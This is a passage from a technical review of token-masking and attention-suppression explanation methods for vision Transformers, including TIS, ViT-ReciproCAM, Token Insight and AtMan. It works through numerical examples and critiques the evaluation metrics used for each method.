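4. Return to the start of the network, just after the model has added the position embeddings. Run the Transformer on these 98 tokens and the class token, and record the class probability.
5. Give each patch the average probability of the runs that included its token, and enlarge the 14 by 14 grid to the size of the image.

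Suppose there are four patches and TIS keeps two at a time. The first run keeps patches 1 and 2 and scores 0.9, the second keeps 2 and 4 and scores 0.6, and the third keeps 3 and 4 and scores 0.1. Each patch gets the average score of the runs that kept it, so patches 1 to 4 get 0.9, 0.75, 0.1 and 0.35. This averaging has the same effect as the coverage correction in ViT-CX.

TIS needs 1,025 forward passes, but all except the first process about half the usual number of tokens, so the total computation is roughly that of 500 full passes. ViT-CX averages 127 passes on this model. Englebert and colleagues also report good results with only 128 groups, which would take about half as much computation as ViT-CX.

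Every run keeps the same number of patches, so no set can score higher just by showing more of the image. But TIS relies on the model still working normally with half of its tokens missing. Covert and colleagues found that the predictions of ordinary ViTs drift when more than a quarter of the tokens are removed.

### The case against pixel masks

Englebert and colleagues object that ViT-CX's masked images are outliers, because they contain structures unrelated to the original picture. These structures can look like evidence for another class, which lowers the probability of the class of interest even if the evidence for it is intact. Suppose there are only two classes, and a photograph has a logit of 4 for "dog" and 1 for "crossword puzzle". The probability of "dog" is 0.95. If a mask raises the puzzle logit to 5 and leaves the dog logit at 4, the probability of "dog" drops to 0.27, and the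 hidden region looks important.

The noise in ViT-CX leaves the hidden patches in the sequence, whereas TIS removes them before the first attention step.

Englebert and colleagues ran TIS and ten other methods on 5,000 ImageNet images to compare the finished maps. These are some of their results for DeiT-B, with a mean colour as the baseline for deletion and insertion. Integrated Gradients averages gradients at several points between a blank image and the real one.

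| Method | Deletion (lower is better) | Insertion | Pointing game |
|---|---|---|---|
| TIS | 0.15 | 0.57 | 82.5% |
| ViT-CX | 0.20 | 0.51 | 70.0% |
| RISE | 0.25 | 0.55 | 76.6% |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.14 | 0.32 | 29.7% |

TIS also did better than ViT-CX on both deletion and insertion with black, blurred and random baselines. These tests repainted pixels instead of removing tokens, so they didn't favour TIS by matching its method. However, TIS also uses more masks than ViT-CX and draws on all layers, among other differences, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from avoiding outliers.

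The results for ViT-CX on ViT-B are less reliable. With the mean-colour baseline, the table lists an insertion score of 0.51, a deletion score of 0.20 and a difference of 0.28, but the two scores differ by 0.31. Five of the eight scores are identical to those for DeiT-B, which suggests a copying mistake. ViT-CX also scores only 70% in the pointing game here, whereas Xie and colleagues measured 86% to 87% on the same two kinds of model. Different model weights or settings may explain the gap, but each team found its own method better than its rivals on most tests.

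Integrated Gradients had slightly better (lower) deletion scores than TIS. Englebert and colleagues compared what the two methods had removed from a photograph of a jacamar, a tropical bird, after 50 steps. Integrated Gradients had removed scattered pixels and left the bird easy to recognise, while TIS had covered the bird. Integrated Gradients' low score may therefore partly reflect the model's reaction to scattered gaps.

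TIS can also give a strange map for a class that the model considers very unlikely. For one photograph labelled "kite", the model gave "bald eagle" a probability of 0.998 and "kite" only 0.0004. The map for "bald eagle" highlighted the bird, and the map for "kite" highlighted the background. Englebert and colleagues take this as proof that TIS is specific to the class. But hiding the bird removes the evidence for "bald eagle", so the probability of "kite" can rise without any evidence of a kite. When they removed the model's final softmax, the map for "kite" highlighted the bird again, but the maps became less specific to the class.

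### ViT-ReciproCAM: masking just before the last layer

A full forward pass repeats a lot of work if only a few tokens change. Byun and Lee (2023), in *ViT-ReciproCAM*, save most of this work by intervening near the end of the network:

1. Run the image as far as the last layer and store the 197 normalised tokens that enter its attention step.
2. For each of the 196 grid positions, make a copy in which the patch tokens at all other positions are zero. Leave the class token as it is.
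3. Run the rest of the network on each copy and record the class probability.
4. Arrange the 196 probabilities on the grid and rescale them to run from 0 to 1.

A second version keeps a token and its eight neighbours, using weights that decrease with distance from the centre. Both versions need one full pass and 196 passes through a single layer, which in a 12-layer network is about as much computation as 17 full passes. On an NVIDIA RTX 3090 graphics card, an explanation took 86 milliseconds, compared with 132 milliseconds for Relevance, a method by Chefer, Gur and Wolf that combines gradients with attention from all layers.

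ViT-ReciproCAM needs no gradients, so it also works in software that can only run a trained model. Open Edge Platform's *Explainable AI (XAI)*, the documentation of a toolkit for training vision models, lists it as the default explanation method for Transformers.

The procedure is much weaker than showing the model a single patch, even though it resembles a keep-only test, because the tokens set to zero stay in the sequence and still receive attention. Suppose the class token's attention logit is 3 for the kept patch and 2 for itself. The logit for each of the 195 zeroed patches is 0 if we ignore bias terms. The kept patch then gets an attention weight of 0.09, compared with 0.73 if the zeroed patches were removed.

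The residual connection also bypasses the mask. The last layer adds its attention output to the incoming class token, which has already collected information from the whole image in the previous 11 layers. The test therefore measures only what a position contributes in the last attention step. If the class token picked up the evidence for a dog's ear in the eighth layer, the test may not attribute that evidence to the ear.

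Byun and Lee see the intact residual connection as an advantage. When they instead masked the previous layer's output, which also changes the residual path, their score on ADCC, a combined evaluation measure, fell for all three models they tested.

### What the ADCC gain means

*Revisiting The Evaluation of Class Activation Mapping for Explainability* (Poppi, Cornia and colleagues, 2021) introduced ADCC because a useless map can get excellent results on average drop and average increase, the two measures from the original Score-CAM test. The paper's example, "Fake-CAM", is a map that is 1 everywhere except for a single 0 in the corner. Multiplying an image by this map changes almost nothing, so Fake-CAM's average drop on VGG-16 was 0.15%, compared with 26% for Score-CAM.

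ADCC combines average drop with two other measures:

- Coherency compares the map with a new one made from the masked image. It is their correlation, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.
- Complexity is the average value of the map, so a map that highlights less of the image has a lower complexity.

The score is the harmonic mean of coherency, 1 − complexity and 1 − average drop:

ADCC = 3 / (1/coherency + 1/(1 − complexity) + 1/(1 − average drop))

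A harmonic mean is low if any one of its parts is low. Fake-CAM has a complexity of almost 1, so its ADCC is close to 0.

Byun and Lee evaluated their maps on all 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. The table gives their results for DeiT-B in percent:

| Method | Average drop | Coherency | Complexity | ADCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 55.3 | 79.4 | 13.2 | 64.5 |
| ViT-ReciproCAM, one token | 33.6 | 70.2 | 53.5 | 59.0 |
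| ViT-ReciproCAM, 3 by 3 tokens | 25.8 | 88.6 | 46.4 | 69.1 |

The paper reports that ViT-ReciproCAM improves on Relevance by 4.58% to 5.80%, meaning percentage points of ADCC. The score rises from 64.53 to 69.11 on DeiT-B and from 64.54 to 70.34 on the smaller DeiT-S. Only the version that keeps nine tokens achieves these gains. The version that keeps one did worse than Relevance on both models.

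The average value of the 3 by 3 map is also more than three times that of the Relevance map, so it leaves much more of the image visible, which alone would reduce the average drop. ADCC penalises the extra brightness, but not enough to prevent a trivial map from scoring well. Suppose a method always returns a map that is 0.5 nearly everywhere, and halving the pixel values lowers the class score by 10%. Its coherency is 1 and its complexity is 0.5, so its ADCC is 3 / (1 + 2 + 1.11) = 0.73, higher than any score in the table.

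In *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM*, Domeniconi, Stramiglio and colleagues (2026) tested such a trivial map on 1,000 ImageNet images with four networks, including a small Swin Transformer. Its ADCC was comparable to that of real explanation methods. They propose replacing average drop with a test that compares removing the least important pixels with removing the most important ones. The trivial map scored low on this test. The ADCC gain is therefore weak evidence that ViT-ReciproCAM's maps are more faithful than those of Relevance.

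### Whether an internal token still represents its patch

ViT-ReciproCAM assigns the effect of a last-layer token to the patch where that token started. TIS also uses embeddings from deep layers, but only to choose which patches to test. It removes those patches before any mixing between tokens, so if an embedding no longer matches its original patch, the test is less useful, but TIS still assigns the result to the patches it removed.

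Two papers offer some support for the assumption. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (2021) reports that even in higher layers, tokens from the interior of an image resemble their own patch more than any other, while tokens at the edge resemble edge patches in general. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) likewise found that patch tokens stay local until the last layer, which mixes them thoroughly. After that layer, a single patch token was enough to classify 75.75% of validation images correctly on average. ViT-ReciproCAM masks the tokens just before they are mixed.

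In some models, however, a few tokens stop representing their patches much earlier. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) examined patch tokens whose vectors are unusually long. A simple classifier recognised the image's class much more often from one of these tokens than from a normal one, which suggests that they hold information about the whole image. They had also lost information about their own patch. If such a token comes from a patch of empty sky, a map based on internal tokens may highlight the sky.

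Wyatt, Willoughby and colleagues (2026), in *Token Pruning Needs a Protected Sink Token*, tested how much this matters by removing tokens at four depths, from the input to three quarters of the way through the network. For each image, they made 1,000 random selections, each keeping about 10% of the patches, and compared the class probability with and without each token. If tokens still represent their patches deeper in the network, the patches should rank similarly at every depth.

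That was the case for seven of the eight models, with average rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.91. DeiT-B, the model in Byun and Lee's main test, had 0.83. The exception was SigLIP 2, an image encoder trained on pictures with text, which had only 0.28. It was the only model without a class token or any other extra token, so information about the whole image collected in a few patch tokens, often in the background, and the random selections usually removed them.

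When Wyatt and colleagues removed tokens halfway through SigLIP 2, only 8.7% of the selections preserved the original prediction. Always keeping the five longest token vectors raised this to 36.6% and moved most of the measured importance onto the object, while keeping five random tokens raised it only to 11.7%. Anyone who masks internal tokens should first check for unusually long vectors, especially in a model without a class token. These results may not apply to ViT-ReciproCAM, which intervenes later in the network than any depth tested.

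Removing tokens later in the network saves a lot of computation. Wyatt and colleagues removed 90% of the tokens halfway through, which let them run 1,000 tests with about as much computation as 47 full passes.

### Token Insight: removing tokens until the prediction changes

A single leave-out test can miss evidence that appears in several places. Kang, Vankerschaver and Ozbulak (2025), in *Identifying Critical Tokens for Accurate Predictions in Transformer-based Medical Imaging Models*, address this with a method called Token Insight:

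1. Run the model on the full image and record its prediction and confidence.
2. Drop each remaining patch token in turn, and record the confidence without it.
3. Permanently delete the token whose absence lowered the confidence most.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the model predicts another class.

The output is an ordered list of tokens that together were enough to change the prediction when removed. Suppose the earlier image of two dog faces, A and B, also shows a patch of grass, and the model gives "dog" these probabilities:

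| Patches left | Probability of "dog" |
|---|---|
| A, B and grass | 0.98 |
| B and grass | 0.95 |
| A and grass | 0.97 |
| A and B | 0.98 |
| B only | 0.94 |
| Grass only | 0.05 |

Removing each one alone gives A an importance of 0.03, B 0.01 and the grass 0, so nothing seems to matter much. Token Insight deletes A first. Removing B in the second round then lowers the probability from 0.95 to 0.05 and changes the prediction. The list contains both faces but not the grass.

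The size of each drop depends on the order of removal. B's drop is 30 times as large as A's, although the model could use either face. The drops are therefore a poor measure of the two patches' relative importance.

The list can also be longer than necessary. If removing some third patch lowered the confidence slightly more than removing A, the method would remove that patch first, even if removing the two faces would have been enough. Kang, Vankerschaver and Ozbulak believe their lists come close to the smallest possible sets, but they have not proved how close.

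With 196 tokens, the first round takes 196 passes, the second 195, and so on. Including the pass for the full image, k removals take

1 + k(393 − k) / 2

forward passes. That is 197 for one removal, 1,916 for ten and 8,576 for fifty. Removing every token would take 19,307 passes, though they become faster as the sequence gets shorter. By the fiftieth removal, more than a quarter of the tokens are gone, and the model may be reacting partly to the incomplete sequence.

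### Tests on colonoscopy images

Kang, Vankerschaver and Ozbulak tested Token Insight on models that detect polyps, which are growths on the lining of the colon. The full dataset has 9,500 colonoscopy images from 1,600 patients. They trained four versions of ViT-B/16, one from scratch and three already pretrained on ImageNet. One of the three was pretrained on labelled images, another with DINO, which learns without labels by matching the outputs of two copies of a network, and the last with MAE, which learns to reconstruct hidden parts of images. The three pretrained models reached about 99% accuracy, and the one trained from scratch reached 95.3%.

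Token Insight removed tokens from images with polyps until the prediction changed to "no polyp". The DINO model and the one pretrained with labels needed fewer removals than the other two models, and removing a single token affected them more. These two models therefore seem to rely on fewer patches. One sentence in the paper contradicts this, but its later discussion supports it. In all four models, confidence fell slowly at first and then steeply, as in the example with two dog faces.

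In some images, the method picked out medically irrelevant tokens, particularly for the MAE model and the one trained from scratch. A highly accurate model may therefore be using a shortcut, such as an irrelevant feature that often appears alongside polyps. The paper shows only a few examples and doesn't report how often this happens.

### Looking for evidence outside the object

In *Detecting Regional Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers via Token Discarding*, first posted in September 2025, another team led by Kang used token dropping to search for such shortcuts on a larger scale. They remove one token at a time, putting each back before removing the next, and compare the drops in confidence from removing tokens inside and outside a box drawn around the object.

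Kang, Anzaku and colleagues summarise the comparison with two ratios. M-TSI divides the largest drop outside the box by the largest drop inside it. A-TSI does the same with the average drops. A ratio above 1 points to a shortcut. Suppose three tokens inside the box cause drops of 0.05, 0.03 and 0.01, and four outside cause drops of 0.06, 0, 0 and 0. M-TSI is 0.06 / 0.05 = 1.2 and A-TSI is 0.015 / 0.03 = 0.5, so only M-TSI points to a shortcut. M-TSI is therefore better at finding a small watermark. In several ImageNet photographs, the most influential tokens lay on a watermark.

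They applied this to three ViT-B/16 models, one trained with labels, one with DINO and one with MAE, after excluding 11,221 images in which the box covered almost the whole image. On the 26,317 images that all three models classified correctly, the mean M-TSI was 0.64 for the model trained with labels, 0.35 for DINO and 0.68 for MAE. Models with the same architecture can thus differ greatly in how much they depend on an object's surroundings. On images that at least one model got wrong, the means were higher, between 0.83 and 0.94.

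A high ratio doesn't always indicate a shortcut. "Ping-pong ball", "puck" and "space bar" had the highest average M-TSI on correctly classified images for all three models. When Kang, Anzaku and colleagues inspected several hundred high-scoring images, they found tiny objects, boxes that missed part of the object, and classes that look almost the same, such as "space bar" and "typewriter keyboard". People in sports photographs also attracted the models' attention. A model that recognises a ping-pong ball by the table and the player may be using a shortcut, but when the box covers only one key on a keyboard, any use of the other keys looks like a shortcut too.

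Redundant evidence can inflate the ratio too. If an object covers many similar patches, removing one may lower the confidence by only 0.001. A background token that lowers it by 0.004 would then produce an M-TSI of 4, although neither token matters much. The confidence drops should be reported along with the ratio.

As a check, the team added noise to either the object or its surroundings in 4,375 images and looked at which change lowered the model's confidence more. In 59.5% to 79.5% of images, depending on the model and the ratio, this test and the token ratios agreed on whether the model relied more on the surroundings than on the object. Agreement was highest for DINO. Two random guesses would agree half of the time, so the lower figure is weak support for the ratios.

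The team also trained models to classify breast masses on mammograms. In some images with high ratios, influential tokens lay outside the breast, for example on fat tissue in the chest. A radiologist can see that this is the wrong place to look without knowing anything about the model, but the tokens show only where the influence comes from. To find out what the model responds to there, one would have to change the tissue's brightness, texture and position separately and measure the prediction each time.

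## AtMan: suppressing the attention paid to a token

AtMan, short for "attention manipulation", reduces the model's attention to a token, whereas token dropping removes the token entirely. Deiseroth and colleagues built it for generative models, which generate text one token at a time and may take an image as part of the prompt, so using it on a ViT classifier requires some adaptation.

### The procedure

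AtMan starts from a prompt, which can contain text tokens, image tokens or both, and a target whose probability it explains, such as the word "panda". It works as follows:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the target's cross-entropy loss, L = −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives the target.
2. Choose a token i. In every layer and every head, multiply the attention logits towards token i by 1 − f. Deiseroth and colleagues set f to 0.9, so these logits shrink to a tenth.
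3. Run the model with this change and record the new loss, Lᵢ.
4. Take the rise in loss, Lᵢ − L, as the relevance of token i.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every other token.

If the target consists of several tokens, AtMan averages their scores.

In one example, the prompt is "Ben likes to eat burgers and", and the target is "fries". The original loss is 1.72, which corresponds to a probability of 0.18. Suppressing "burgers" raises the loss to 14.2, so "burgers" has a relevance of about 12.5. When Deiseroth and colleagues suppressed each of the other five words in turn, the loss was between 0.89 and 2.29. For two of these words, the loss fell below 1.72, so suppressing them made "fries" more likely and their relevance is negative.

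The rise in loss is the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities:

Lᵢ − L = log(p / pᵢ)

A fall in probability from 0.90 to 0.45 gives the same relevance, 0.69, as a fall from 0.02 to 0.01. The second fall would be negligible in methods that average probabilities, such as ViT-CX and TIS.

A score's sign shows whether suppressing the token makes the completion less or more likely. Aleph Alpha, the German company behind the method, offers it as a service. Its user guide, *Explainability*, gives the example of the completion "cheese" after the prompt "I am French. My favourite food is". "French" has a score of 1.214, so suppressing it makes "cheese" 3.4 times less likely, while "am" has a score of −0.246, so suppressing it makes "cheese" 1.3 times more likely. The service can also return absolute or squared scores, which hide this difference.

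A prompt with n tokens takes n + 1 forward passes. Each pass gives a probability for every word in the model's vocabulary, so the same passes can explain several one-token targets, such as "bear" and "couch" in the same picture. Suppressing several tokens together takes fewer passes. According to Aleph Alpha's reference page *Explanation*, users can divide an image's 12 by 12 grid of tokens into a 6 by 6 or 3 by 3 grid of tiles, which takes 36 or 9 suppressed passes instead of 144.

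It is simpler to think of AtMan as a soft leave-out test inside the network than as an approximation to an influence function, which estimates how a model would differ if a piece of data had been missing from its training. Deiseroth and colleagues present the rise in loss as such an approximation, but AtMan never changes the model's weights, and they don't show that suppressing attention has a similar effect to retraining.

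The same intervention can also steer what a model writes. Aleph Alpha's *Attention manipulation (AtMan)* gives the prompt "Hello, my name is Lucas. I like soccer and basketball. Today I will", which the model continues with "play soccer". When "soccer" is suppressed, the model continues with "play basketball with my friends". A negative f amplifies a token instead of suppressing it. AtMan's explanations are based on the same kind of shift in the output, measured as a change in the target's probability.

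### Which attention logits change

The attention logits of one head form a square matrix. The entry in row a and column b is computed from the query of token a and the key of token b, and it determines how much token a attends to token b. AtMan scales the column of the chosen token, which changes how much every token attends to it.

The paper's text and diagram both describe a column, but the indices in its formula select a row. A program that followed the indices would change how the chosen token distributes its own attention, but the other tokens would still attend to it as much as before. For example, if the chosen token attends to three tokens with logits of 2, 0 and −2, multiplying the row by 0.1 gives 0.2, 0 and −0.2, so its attention becomes almost even, with weights of 0.40, 0.33 and 0.27.

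AtMan scales the column in every layer because information can travel through a Transformer by many routes. If AtMan suppressed the token for a dog's ear only in the fifth layer, the class token could still receive the same information in the sixth, either from the ear's token or from a neighbouring token that already carried it. When Deiseroth and colleagues suppressed tokens in one layer at a time on some of their images, no single layer worked as well as all of them together, although layers in the second half of the network had more effect.

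Even when AtMan suppresses a token in all layers, the residual connection still carries that token's own vector forward without using attention. In the burgers example, the model predicts the next word from the final vector of "and". Scaling the column of "and" does not remove the word from that vector, so AtMan may underestimate the influence of the last word of a prompt.

### Suppressing similar tokens together

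Suppressing one image token often has little effect because other tokens contain the same evidence, as with the two dog faces.

AtMan's remedy is to suppress similar tokens at the same time, which Deiseroth and colleagues call correlated token suppression. They calculate the cosine similarity s between the chosen token's embedding and every other embedding at the input of the Transformer. If the similarity is below a threshold κ (kappa) of 0.7, they replace it with 0. The printed formula multiplies each token's column by

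(1 − f) + f(1 − s)

The two terms in f alone cancel, which leaves 1 − fs. With f = 0.9, this gives the following factors:

| Similarity to the chosen token | Factor on the attention logits |
|---|---|
| 1 (the token itself) | 0.1 |
| 0.9 | 0.19 |
| 0.7 | 0.37 |
| Below 0.7 | 1 (no change) |

Suppose the two dog faces have a similarity of 0.9, and a patch of grass has a similarity of 0.3 to each of them. When AtMan tests the first face, it multiplies the logits towards that face by 0.1 and those towards the second by 0.19. This removes much of the evidence from both faces, and the loss rises. The same happens when AtMan tests the second face, so both get high relevance. When AtMan tests the grass, it changes only the logits towards that patch.

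The factors stay the same in all layers, even though the embeddings change. Deiseroth and colleagues also tried calculating similarity from each layer's queries and keys, and tried other similarity measures, but the maps were worse.

The first version of the paper, from January 2023, has a different formula that, taken literally, would suppress every token except the chosen one, including unrelated ones. An implementation should follow the later version.

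With correlated suppression, a token's relevance is the effect of suppressing its whole group rather than the token alone, so a patch can get a high value because of its neighbours in the embedding space. If a patch of snow has a similarity of 0.8 to a polar bear's fur, suppressing the snow also suppresses the fur, and the snow looks relevant. When a group is large, all its members get similar values, which makes the map smoother but less precise.

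The threshold also creates a sudden jump in suppression. A token with a similarity of 0.70 has its logits multiplied by 0.37, while one with 0.69 is unaffected. A small change in the image could move a token across the threshold.

AtMan also handles redundancy only between tokens with similar embeddings. If a dog's face and tail are each enough for the prediction but have different embeddings, AtMan tests them separately and may score both as unimportant.

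### What multiplication does to the attention weights

Suppose a token attends to three others with logits of 2, 0 and −2. The exponentials are 7.389, 1 and 0.135, which add up to 8.524. Dividing each by this sum gives attention weights of 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016.

Multiplying the first logit by 0.1 changes it from 2 to 0.2. Its exponential falls to 1.221, and its weight drops to 0.518. The weights of the other two rise to 0.424 and 0.057.

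Multiplying the third logit by 0.1 raises it from −2 to −0.2. Its exponential rises from 0.135 to 0.819 and its weight from 0.016 to 0.089, so the token that the intervention was supposed to suppress gets over five times as much attention. Multiplying the second logit has no effect because it is 0.

AtMan's multiplication therefore suppresses a token only where its logit is positive. If a token has weight w and logit h, multiplying h by 1 − f multiplies the token's odds, w / (1 − w), by exp(−fh). With f = 0.9, this factor is 0.17 for h = 2 and 6.0 for h = −2. For a token that a head almost completely ignores, with h = −10, it is about 8,100.

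A token can have a positive logit in one head and a negative one in another. AtMan then reduces attention to the token in some heads and increases it in others, and the token's relevance reflects the combined effect. An irrelevant patch could get a high relevance because heads that normally give it little attention start mixing its contents into other tokens, which may disturb the prediction.

The zero point of the logits is also arbitrary. Adding 3 to all three logits gives 5, 3 and 1 and leaves the softmax weights unchanged. But multiplying the first logit by 0.1 now lowers its weight to 0.067 instead of 0.518, and multiplying the third by 0.1 lowers its weight to 0.007 instead of raising it.

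This can happen in practice because many ViTs add a learned bias vector to every key. The bias adds the same amount to all the logits in a row, so it doesn't change the attention weights, but it does change how AtMan's multiplication affects them. Two networks that give identical outputs for every image could therefore get different AtMan maps.

### Adding a constant or masking the token

In an appendix, Deiseroth and colleagues point out that setting a logit to 0 doesn't remove the token, since its exponential is still 1. They propose adding a negative number, written log(f), to the logit instead. Here f has to mean the share that remains. A share of 0.1 adds −2.30, while the earlier setting of f = 0.9 would add only −0.11.

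Adding log 0.1 to a token's logit multiplies the token's odds by exactly 0.1, whatever the logit is, so it always suppresses the token. The effect is the same if a constant is added to every logit in the row. Full masking is the extreme case, where the added number is minus infinity and the token's weight becomes 0.

Aleph Alpha's service adds log 0.1 by default. It also has a multiplying option that first shifts each row using its lowest logit. The documentation prints this formula with two minus signs in a row, but it is presumably meant to subtract the minimum so that no logit is negative. In the example, that would turn 2, 0 and −2 into 4, 2 and 0 before the multiplication.

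The next table shows the weight of each token when the method changes that token alone.

| Change to the token's logit | Token with logit 2 | Token with logit 0 | Token with logit −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 |
| Multiply by 0.1 | 0.518 | 0.117 | 0.089 |
| Subtract the row's minimum, then multiply by 0.1 | 0.151 | 0.021 | 0.016 |
| Add log 0.1 | 0.394 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Mask completely | 0 | 0 | 0 |

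Multiplication is the mildest of these changes here, but not for large logits. Multiplying a logit of 10 by 0.1 lowers it by 9, while adding log 0.1 lowers it by only 2.3. The two have the same effect at a logit of about 2.6.

The additive version did slightly better than multiplication without correlated suppression, but slightly worse with it. This arithmetic suggests that the additive version should make better maps, and Deiseroth and colleagues write that it seemed more natural in principle. Their only explanation for the worse result is that the additive version skews the factors for similar tokens. One difference is that it always adds log 0.37 to the logit of a token with a similarity of 0.7, which lowers the logit by about 1. Multiplication lowers a logit of 8 by 5, so it weakens the neighbours that receive the most attention much more.

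The default settings of Aleph Alpha's service fit this result, because they use the additive version and do not suppress similar tokens. The documentation for the company's Python software, *aleph_alpha_client package*, lists the same two defaults for controlling attention. The service therefore produces explanations with a different procedure from the paper's unless the user changes both settings.

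Deiseroth and colleagues chose f = 0.9 and κ = 0.7 by trying many combinations on a random sample of OpenImages, the labelled photo dataset they also used for their main image test. They scored each combination partly by precision, the share of a map's relevance that falls on the labelled object.

The first version of the paper prints the precision scores from such a sweep. Its horizontal axis seems to show the factor that multiplies the logits, since the best results are near 0.1. These are some of the scores:

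| Factor on the logits | Chosen token only | Similar tokens too (κ = 0.7) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.54 | 0.59 |
| 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.65 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Suppressing similar tokens at a factor of 0.1 raised precision from 0.58 to 0.65. The exact threshold mattered less, with scores of 0.64 or 0.65 for every value from 0.1 to 0.8.

The evidence on masking is harder to interpret. Deiseroth and colleagues report that masking single tokens always did worse than their milder suppression of whole groups. But they describe the masked case as multiplying the logits by 1 − f, which isn't full masking. The comparison also changes both the strength of the suppression and the number of tokens suppressed.

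Precision falls from 0.65 to 0.59 when the factor changes from 0.1 to 0. This is better evidence that a milder change works best, because both versions suppress similar tokens. But the drop is surprisingly large, since the same change in the three-token example lowers the first token's weight only from 0.518 to 0.468. The program may have treated 0 as a special case, for example by masking the token completely. Settling this would require running the multiplicative, additive and fully masked versions on the same groups of tokens.

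### Whether leaving the values alone avoids a distribution shift

AtMan changes only the attention logits and leaves the value vectors unchanged. Deiseroth and colleagues argue that it therefore avoids the distribution shift caused by methods that cover parts of the input, which make the model process inputs unlike its training data.

This is partly right, because AtMan adds no black squares or sharp edges to the image and leaves the number of tokens unchanged. Each head still produces a weighted average of value vectors, with weights that add up to 1.

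But the average changes. Suppose the value vectors of the three tokens in the example are single numbers, 10, 0 and −10. When AtMan multiplies the first logit by 0.1, the head's output falls from 8.5 to 4.6. The residual connection adds this output to the token, and the next layer calculates its queries, keys and values from the result. So the values also change from the second layer on, even though AtMan never modifies them directly.

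AtMan also suppresses attention to a token in all heads and layers at once. A real photograph might lead some heads to ignore a patch, but it is unlikely to affect every head in every layer this way. With correlated suppression, AtMan can weaken a large part of the image in a single pass. If an object fills half of the image and its tokens resemble one another, AtMan weakens well over a quarter of the patches. Covert and colleagues saw predictions start to drift when a quarter were missing, although weakened tokens may cause less drift than missing ones.

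The burgers example calls for caution, because part of the high loss may come from the model's reaction to the intervention. With "burgers" suppressed, the loss for "fries" was 14.2, a probability of less than one in a million. A model that guessed at random among 50,000 tokens would have a lower loss of log 50,000, or 10.8. Someone who read "Ben likes to eat" followed by an illegible word and "and" would not think "fries" that unlikely, so the missing evidence alone doesn't easily explain the loss.

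One could measure the shift by suppressing random tokens in many images and checking whether the predictions collapse into a few classes, as Jain and colleagues did with painted patches. Deiseroth and colleagues report no such test. Their benchmarks compare AtMan's maps with human labels, which doesn't measure the shift.

### Whether an image token still stands for its place

AtMan shows the relevance of an image token at that token's place in the grid. This assumes that the model processes the information from each input token mainly at that token's position, as Deiseroth and colleagues state in a footnote to the first version of their paper. Whether the assumption holds depends on how the image was processed before AtMan's first intervention, and the two main models they tested differ in this respect.

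MAGMA combines a language model with the image encoder from CLIP, a system trained to match images with their captions. In *MAGMA* (2021), the encoder turns the image into a grid of feature vectors, and a linear layer converts each vector to the size the language model uses. The converted vectors are image tokens, which go into the language model in the same way as words. For the CLIP encoder RN50x16, the grid is 12 by 12, which matches the 144 image tokens in AtMan's experiments.

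AtMan suppresses attention only in MAGMA's language model, after the image encoder has run. The encoder, RN50x16, is a convolutional network, so AtMan doesn't explain a vision Transformer here. AtMan's maps show which image tokens the language model uses, but the encoder may have mixed information from different parts of the photograph into each token. If a token at the top of the grid contains information about a dog in the middle, AtMan will highlight the top.

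The language model processes tokens in order, and each token can attend only to itself and those before it. Later image tokens can therefore collect information from more of the image, and the last can collect it from all the other image tokens. When Deiseroth and colleagues adapted attention rollout, a method that follows attention weights through the layers, its maps had large artefacts at the last two image positions. They thought this ordering might be the cause.

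AtMan's maps have artefacts too. Without correlated suppression, they often highlighted a token at the edge of the image instead of the object. Deiseroth and colleagues suspect that information accumulates at the edges as it passes through the layers, much as a few tokens in some ViTs collect information about the whole image. Correlated suppression removed this artefact in their four example images, but they report that weaker artefacts often remain elsewhere.

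BLIP has separate models for encoding the image, encoding the question and generating the answer. Deiseroth and colleagues apply AtMan only to the image encoder, which is a vision Transformer. Its tokens start as individual patches, and AtMan intervenes from the first layer on, before attention has mixed them. Each token therefore corresponds to a place in the image much more reliably than in MAGMA.

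However, AtMan leaves a different gap in BLIP because it doesn't change the cross-attention through which the other models receive the encoder's output. In cross-attention, the tokens of one model attend to those of another. If AtMan suppresses the token of a dog's ear, the other image tokens attend to it less, but the ear's own vector still passes through the encoder along the residual connections, and the next model can use it. In MAGMA, the words attend to the image tokens inside the same Transformer that AtMan changes, so the suppression also applies to the words' attention. One could close the gap in BLIP by also scaling the cross-attention logits for the suppressed token.

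Deiseroth and colleagues cite AtMan's good benchmark scores on both models as a sign that information stays at its original position. This evidence is indirect, because a map can overlap well with a large object even if each token also contains information from its surroundings. A direct check would repaint one small square of the photograph and measure how much each of the 144 token vectors changes. If distant tokens change as much as the token at that square, the map's coordinates are unreliable.

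### Applying AtMan to a ViT classifier

For ViT-B/16, the target is a class, and the loss is −log p for that class. A complete map takes one normal pass and 196 passes that each suppress one patch token, and the same passes provide maps for all 1,000 classes. The prediction comes from the class token, which can get information about a patch only through attention, so ViT-B/16 doesn't have the gap found in BLIP. In a ViT that averages its final patch tokens, the suppressed token still contributes its own vector to the average.

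A hierarchical model such as Swin needs more work because it merges neighbouring tokens between stages, so a token from the first stage has no column of its own in the later ones. One would have to decide how strongly to suppress a merged token when only one of its four parts is the target. Aleph Alpha's service has a similar problem when the region to suppress covers only part of a token, and it moves the suppression factor towards 1 in proportion to the uncovered part. A factor of 0.1 would become 0.775 if the region covered a quarter of the token.

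Correlated suppression is harder to transfer to an ordinary ViT. Deiseroth and colleagues chose their threshold for image tokens that CLIP had already processed, and they attribute the usefulness of cosine similarity partly to CLIP's training. At the input of an ordinary ViT, an embedding reflects only a patch's own pixels and its position. Two white patches can have similar embeddings even if one shows a cat and the other a wall, while the embeddings of a cat's ear and paw may be dissimilar. Including position embeddings in the comparison would make similarity depend partly on where the patches are.

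One could calculate the similarities from a later layer, where embeddings are more likely to reflect what an object is. Attention has also mixed the patches by then, but this matters less if the program uses the later embeddings only to choose the groups and still suppresses attention from the first layer on. TIS separates the two steps in the same way. The threshold needs a new sweep either way, and it helps to record how many tokens each test suppresses, because if the average group covers most of the image, nearly every test removes the same evidence and the map can't locate it.

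## What AtMan's experiments show

AtMan does well on tests of whether its map locates a labelled object or answer, but much worse on tests that remove the highlighted pixels and measure the effect.

### Finding a labelled object

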